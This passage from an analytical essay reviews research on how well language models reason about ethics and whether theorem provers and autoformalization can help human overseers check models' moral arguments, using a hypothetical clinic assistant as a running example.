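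People agreed more with the models than with other humans on the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. They agreed less with responses they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. Both findings use a score that averaged agreement with the verdict and agreement with the reason for it, so someone who accepted the verdict but rejected the reason got the same score as someone who did the opposite.

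People's agreement with the justifications also varied with words that don't make an argument better or worse, which suggests that they responded more to the moral position than to the reasoning. Agreement tended to be higher when a justification mentioned "murder", often to say that murdering innocent people is always wrong, and lower when it mentioned "lives" and "deaths", usually to defend sacrificing one person for several.

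One of the models' justifications contains a plain mistake. In the dilemma, policy A has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 deaths and policy B has an 8% chance of causing 10,000. The model chose A "because it has a lower chance of causing deaths", although A has the higher chance. A may still be the better policy, since the expected number of deaths is 100 for A and 800 for B, but the model didn't give that reason.

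A reader who had already worked out that A was better could easily agree with the verdict, skim the justification and agree with that too. The study would count this as full agreement, just as if the reader had checked a good reason and approved of it. Researchers could test whether people notice the mistake by showing some of them a corrected version and seeing whether they agree with it more often.

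## Moral arguments written out by models and checked by computer

The model that treated a 10% chance as lower than an 8% chance was a version of GPT-3.5, and current models rarely make that kind of mistake. Software could also have caught it, because comparing two percentages takes no moral judgement. But before a computer can check a whole moral argument, somebody has to write its premises and steps in a form the computer can process. Researchers have done this by hand for a few famous arguments, and language models can now do much of the work.

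### How well models reason about ethics

Recent tests disagree about how good models are at moral reasoning, partly because they measure different things. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, had 590 people compare moral analyses by six models with those by members of the public. On 12 short dilemmas from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of five measures, even though the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each dilemma. But when new scenarios mixed the morally important features with irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, but the clinic's assistant faces the same difficulty because the patient's request is one line in a long record.

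MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, contains 1,000 dilemmas. Philosophers wrote a checklist for each one, and a language model judges how many items an answer covers. Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these scores understate what models can do. When they asked models to write the checklists themselves, Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 71% for its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas.

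Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' items were too specific by MoReBench's own rules, for example because they combined several demands. After models rewrote those items in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

General items are easier to satisfy, so some rise was inevitable. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% on the revised test, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%. The test may be too easy to tell them apart, though perhaps the small model is that good at ethics. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a checklist can't test whether an argument is valid. There are no human scores on the original task, so nobody knows whether 60% is good or bad.

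Their comparison still suggests that models leave things out of their prose that they would list if asked. A clinic could first ask its assistant what a good answer would have to consider, then ask for a recommendation. The patient's wishes would probably be on the list. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though, because a checklist only has to name a point, while an answer has to use it in the reasoning.

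### Recovering an argument's premises

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave models a task closer to drawing an argument map than to listing considerations. They took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Twelve models saw either the premises and had to supply the conclusion, or the conclusion and had to supply the premises. One argument runs roughly as follows. If only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guaranteed maximum pleasure but cut you off from reality. Refusing isn't irrational, so pleasure isn't the only thing that matters in itself.

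The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.51 out of 1. Here F1 combines the share of a model's claims that match the reference argument with the share of the reference argument that the model recovered. Kierans and colleagues wondered whether the models were refusing to engage with some of the theories, so they read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 produced during the test. It was attempting the task, but losing points over the form of its answers. Models often listed three to six conclusions when the reference had one. A model that gives the right conclusion along with three others scores

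2 × 0.25 × 1 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.4,

so it could find every conclusion and still look mediocre. Models also lost points for splitting a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves.

In follow-up tests with five models, small changes to the instructions made a large difference to scores. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Asking for a single conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.20. With the instructions that worked best for it, each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but these scores are inflated because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing the results. Using the same instructions for every model raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.58.

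The low scores were therefore partly due to the test. But a clinic couldn't give the most helpful instruction, because nobody knows in advance how many premises a new argument needs. The models also did about as well, and sometimes better, without the encyclopedia passage, so they may have been recalling famous arguments, which wouldn't help with an unfamiliar case. The language model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human grader, and no people took the test for comparison.

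The most telling result for an overseer is that expert reviewers rejected about a third of the reference arguments that another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had extracted from the articles to build the test. Some paraphrased the source unfaithfully, some had premises that didn't justify the conclusion, and some had trivial conclusions. These flaws appeared even though the arguments were well known and the articles were carefully written. An overseer who receives a model's argument map usually has no expert to reject the bad arguments.

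### Training models to argue better

Developers could instead train models to write better arguments in the first place. The researchers behind *Consistency Is Not Validity* tried this with a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and judged them against each other in pairs, and training then favoured the winners. These are some of the results on other moral tests:

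| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and more consistent, but slightly worse at judging fables and easier to sway with a loaded question. Someone who tested only its consistency would have concluded that its moral judgement had improved. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the more general worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Other researchers call this the facsimile problem.

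After training, the model also used "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Readers rely on "because" to see which claim supports which, and "though" often introduces a point on the other side. The trained model's arguments might be harder to check as prose, although the researchers didn't test this with people. They trained only one small model, once in each of three ways, so larger models may behave differently. All three versions became more consistent, but their judgments didn't improve.

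A logic program called Z3 played a small part in the experiment, checking whether each training dilemma was a real conflict, in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, all taken from classic novels, 156 passed. However, Z3 checked only a formal summary written by another model. The summary treated every duty as absolute, so it couldn't express that preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a promise, a judgement that often settles a dilemma.

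### Gewirth's argument, line by line

People have formalised a few moral arguments much more carefully. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, worked on Alan Gewirth's attempt to derive a basic moral principle from the mere fact that we act for purposes. In outline, Gewirth argues:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
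2. That purpose is good, at least in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. The same reasoning applies to everyone who acts for purposes, so everyone has this right.

The step from 4 to 5 looks the most doubtful, because my needing something doesn't obviously oblige anyone else. To get a proof that the proof assistant Isabelle would accept, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add two premises and change one. In plain English, they are:

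- If something is necessarily good for an agent, and it is possible, then it ought to happen. (Added)
- If something ought to happen, then it ought to be possible. (Changed from "ought implies can")
- Something is impossible exactly when somebody is successfully interfering with it. (Added)

The argument no longer has a gap. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me, so I ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them, so nobody ought to interfere, which is what it means to have a right to them. Isabelle verifies the whole proof in under a second. A companion program, Nitpick, found a tiny imaginary world in which all the premises are true, so they don't contradict each other.

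*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* describes as minor the problems that the software helped to find and fix. The repairs to the proof are small, but much of the moral argument depends on the premises they added. The logic's symbol for "ought" doesn't record who is under the obligation. The premise about goodness sounds plausible if it means that *I* ought to pursue what I need. By the end of the proof, the same symbol means that *everyone else* ought to leave me alone. A critic of Gewirth could say that the argument changes the meaning of "ought" halfway through, and a proof checker would not detect the change.

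The premise about interference has a stranger consequence because it covers any state of affairs, including the recovery of the clinic's patient. Nobody can cure her cancer, so her recovery is impossible, and the premise then implies that somebody is interfering with it. A weaker premise might be enough for Gewirth's purposes, but the published proof uses this one.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller state and explain each premise, and they say that they aren't defending Gewirth's theory. Their work gives a reader who feels vaguely uneasy about step 5 three specific sentences to accept or reject, which prose discussions of an argument often fail to do. But specialists in logic had to produce those sentences, and the study didn't test whether they help readers judge Gewirth's argument better.

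### A contradiction in Gödel's premises

Computers are more clearly useful when an argument's premises contradict each other. In a 1970 manuscript, the logician Kurt Gödel tried to prove that God necessarily exists. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) recounts how the automated theorem prover Leo-II found a contradiction in his premises that readers had missed. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) has since confirmed the contradiction in a different proof assistant.

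The problem is Gödel's definition of an essence. He defined a thing's essence as a property that necessarily brings with it every property the thing has, but he didn't require the thing to have that property. Nothing can be different from itself, so "whatever is different from itself is also wise" is true for lack of any counterexample, and the same goes for every other property. By Gödel's definition, being different from oneself is therefore an essence of everything.

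Gödel also defined a thing as existing necessarily if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence. His axioms imply that at least one thing could exist necessarily in this sense. But then something would have to have the impossible property, which is a contradiction.

The flaw did little damage, because a later version by the logician Dana Scott adds the missing requirement. But it shows what careful readers can overlook in a page of definitions, and why checking the steps of a proof isn't enough. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply everything, so a proof checker would accept proofs from Gödel's original premises both that God exists and that God doesn't. Somebody has to search separately for contradictions, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did for Gewirth's argument.

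A hospital could use such a search to test moral premises. Suppose it kept a formal list of settled cases, including one where an operation harms a patient in some sense but is not forbidden. That case would contradict the clinic's premise that whatever harms a patient is forbidden, so the software would flag the premise even if the overseer never thought of surgery. But people would first have to agree on the list, so it would help least with the most disputed moral questions.

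### Letting a prover correct the model

Formalising one argument by hand is too slow for everyday advice, so several teams have paired a language model with a theorem prover. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 statements such as "I crushed the frog" and asked it which moral principle the act broke and why. The model then translated its explanation into logical rules, and a solver tried to prove the verdict from them. If the proof failed, the system kept the facts the solver had used, and the model proposed new premises to fill the gap. The system could do this up to three times.

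| | Ordinary step-by-step answer | After three rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, easy cases | 22.9% | 65.1% |
| Valid explanations, hard cases | 10.3% | 55.2% |
| Score for naming the right principle, easy cases | 54.5 | 57.6 |
| Score for naming the right principle, hard cases | 54.1 | 58.6 |

(People scored about 84 out of 100 at naming the right principle.)

The share of valid explanations roughly tripled on the easy cases and rose fivefold on the hard ones, but the system became only slightly better at identifying what was wrong with the act. Most of the new proofs must therefore have supported verdicts, right or wrong, the model would have reached anyway.

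The test for "valid" was also loose, because the solver treated two terms as equivalent if a statistical measure rated their meanings as similar enough. To show that crushing a frog does it physical harm, the model's argument was that crushing is compression and that compression is a pushing force. The solver then matched "pushing force" to "physical harm", with a similarity of 0.82. By the same reasoning, nudging a dog off the sofa would count as physical harm to an animal.

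*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), by the same group, moved to the stricter Isabelle. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), Farjami, Redondi and Valentino then extended that system to 103 cases, 47 of them in bioethics, and ran each case in four logics. GPT-4o produced a valid explanation in 40% of cases with first-order logic, the kind used in the clinic's derivation, and in 78% with a simple logic of obligation and permission. Whether an explanation passes the check therefore depends heavily on a technical choice that most overseers wouldn't know about.

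In one case, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The conclusion is that you ought to treat the patient, and the explanation is that the refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision. Using the simple logic of obligation, the prover couldn't derive the conclusion from this explanation. The model then added a premise that if the benefit is the main consideration and the refusal doesn't count, you ought to treat. The proof still failed, even though this premise is almost the same as the conclusion.

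The proof succeeded in a richer logic with the added premise that the duty to promote well-being takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. Many doctors would accept this premise, but the model added it because the proof needed it, and would presumably have searched in the same way for a premise to support the opposite conclusion. Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about which verdicts are right. Their system starts with the conclusion and revises the explanation until it supports that conclusion.

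Neither study tested human overseers. Quan and colleagues had people label the moral violations and sort some of the failed explanations, but nobody had to decide whether to trust the system. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate whether people would find the repairs natural. These projects are typical in this respect. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) cites a review by Snoswell and colleagues, which found that even studies assessing models' justifications don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision. Provers do check this, but only for the formal version of the reasoning.

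### The clinic's argument in a repair system

A system that repairs arguments can make some flaws harder to see than a plain proof checker would. Here is what would probably happen to the five kinds of flaw in the clinic:

| Flaw | Proof checker alone | Model told to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The patient would in fact take the news calmly | Accepts the premise | Leaves it alone |
| "Doctors ought never to harm a patient" | Accepts the premise | Leaves it alone |
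| "Silence does no harm, so it is permitted" | Rejects the step | Adds "whatever does no harm is permitted" |
| "Harm" means distress in one line and wrongful injury in another, with a symbol for each | Rejects the step | Adds "whatever distresses a patient wrongfully injures her" |
| The patient asked to be told | Doesn't notice that it is missing | May delete it if the first draft mentioned it |

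In the third and fourth rows, the repair turns a bad step into a premise, as a human translator might, and the checker's warning disappears. An overseer might immediately reject the premise "whatever distresses a patient wrongfully injures her", so the repair could even help if the system marked the premises it had added. Unmarked premises would look like part of the original argument.

The last row is the most worrying. Quan and colleagues' system drops facts that the proof doesn't use, treating them as redundant. In one of their examples, about leaving a prison without checking out, it kept three premises about rules and authority but dropped the point that leaving this way could endanger inmates and the public. A proof doesn't use facts that count against its conclusion, so the system can drop those too. If the assistant's first draft had mentioned the patient's request, the system would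 probably have removed it and presented the shorter argument as an improvement.

Developers could reduce this risk by having the system try to prove the opposite conclusion from the same notes. In the clinic, the request would then become the main premise of an argument for telling the patient. If both proofs succeeded, the overseer would know that the notes contain reasons on both sides and that the prover can't determine which are stronger.

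### When the translation is wrong

All these checks apply to the formal version of an argument, but the overseer cares about the original. Researchers call the automatic translation of ordinary language into logic autoformalization. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified definition of the task, at least for first-order logic. According to *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025), one fundamental challenge is automatically checking whether a formal statement means the same as the original.

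Some translations go wrong by saying too little. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns of this in software, where a weak or empty specification can pass every check without capturing what the program should do. Moral rules carry the same risk. Suppose the hospital has a rule that doctors must not give distressing news unless the patient has asked for it. In the symbols of the clinic's derivation (S for severe distress, R for a request, F for forbidden), a model might translate it with either or both of these lines:

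```
A   ∀x (S(x) ∧ ¬R(x) → F(x))
B   ∀x (R(x) → ¬F(x))
```

Line A forbids distressing news that the patient hasn't asked for, and line B permits whatever she has asked for. Most people would take the English rule to mean both, but a translator could defend writing only A, because "unless" is ambiguous.

This choice determines whether the software finds the flaw. If only line A and the patient's request are added to the assistant's premises, the software finds no contradiction, because line A doesn't cover news that she asked for and the assistant's rule about harm still forbids telling her. If line B is added as well, the software finds the contradiction. An overseer who can't read the symbols would see "no conflict found" in the first case and not know that a missing line was the reason. Most doctors and nurses would probably struggle to notice the missing line, given how rarely the Seldens'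 students translated statements into logic correctly.

Translation errors can also mislead researchers. Some of the contradictions that Nokhiz and colleagues counted in models' moral answers could have arisen in translation. If a translator missed a qualification such as "in most cases", two compatible answers could look contradictory. The prover is a smaller source of uncertainty. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) reports that repeated runs on the same formal argument may return different results, so its system takes a majority vote.

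One possible safeguard is to have a second model, which hasn't seen the original, translate the formal version back into English. The overseer could then compare two English texts instead of reading logic. The second model would translate Line A as "distressing news is forbidden if the patient hasn't asked for it". A careful reader might notice that this doesn't cover the case where she has asked, but a hurried reader might approve it because the two sentences sound similar. Researchers could plant translation errors like this one and count how many overseers catch them.
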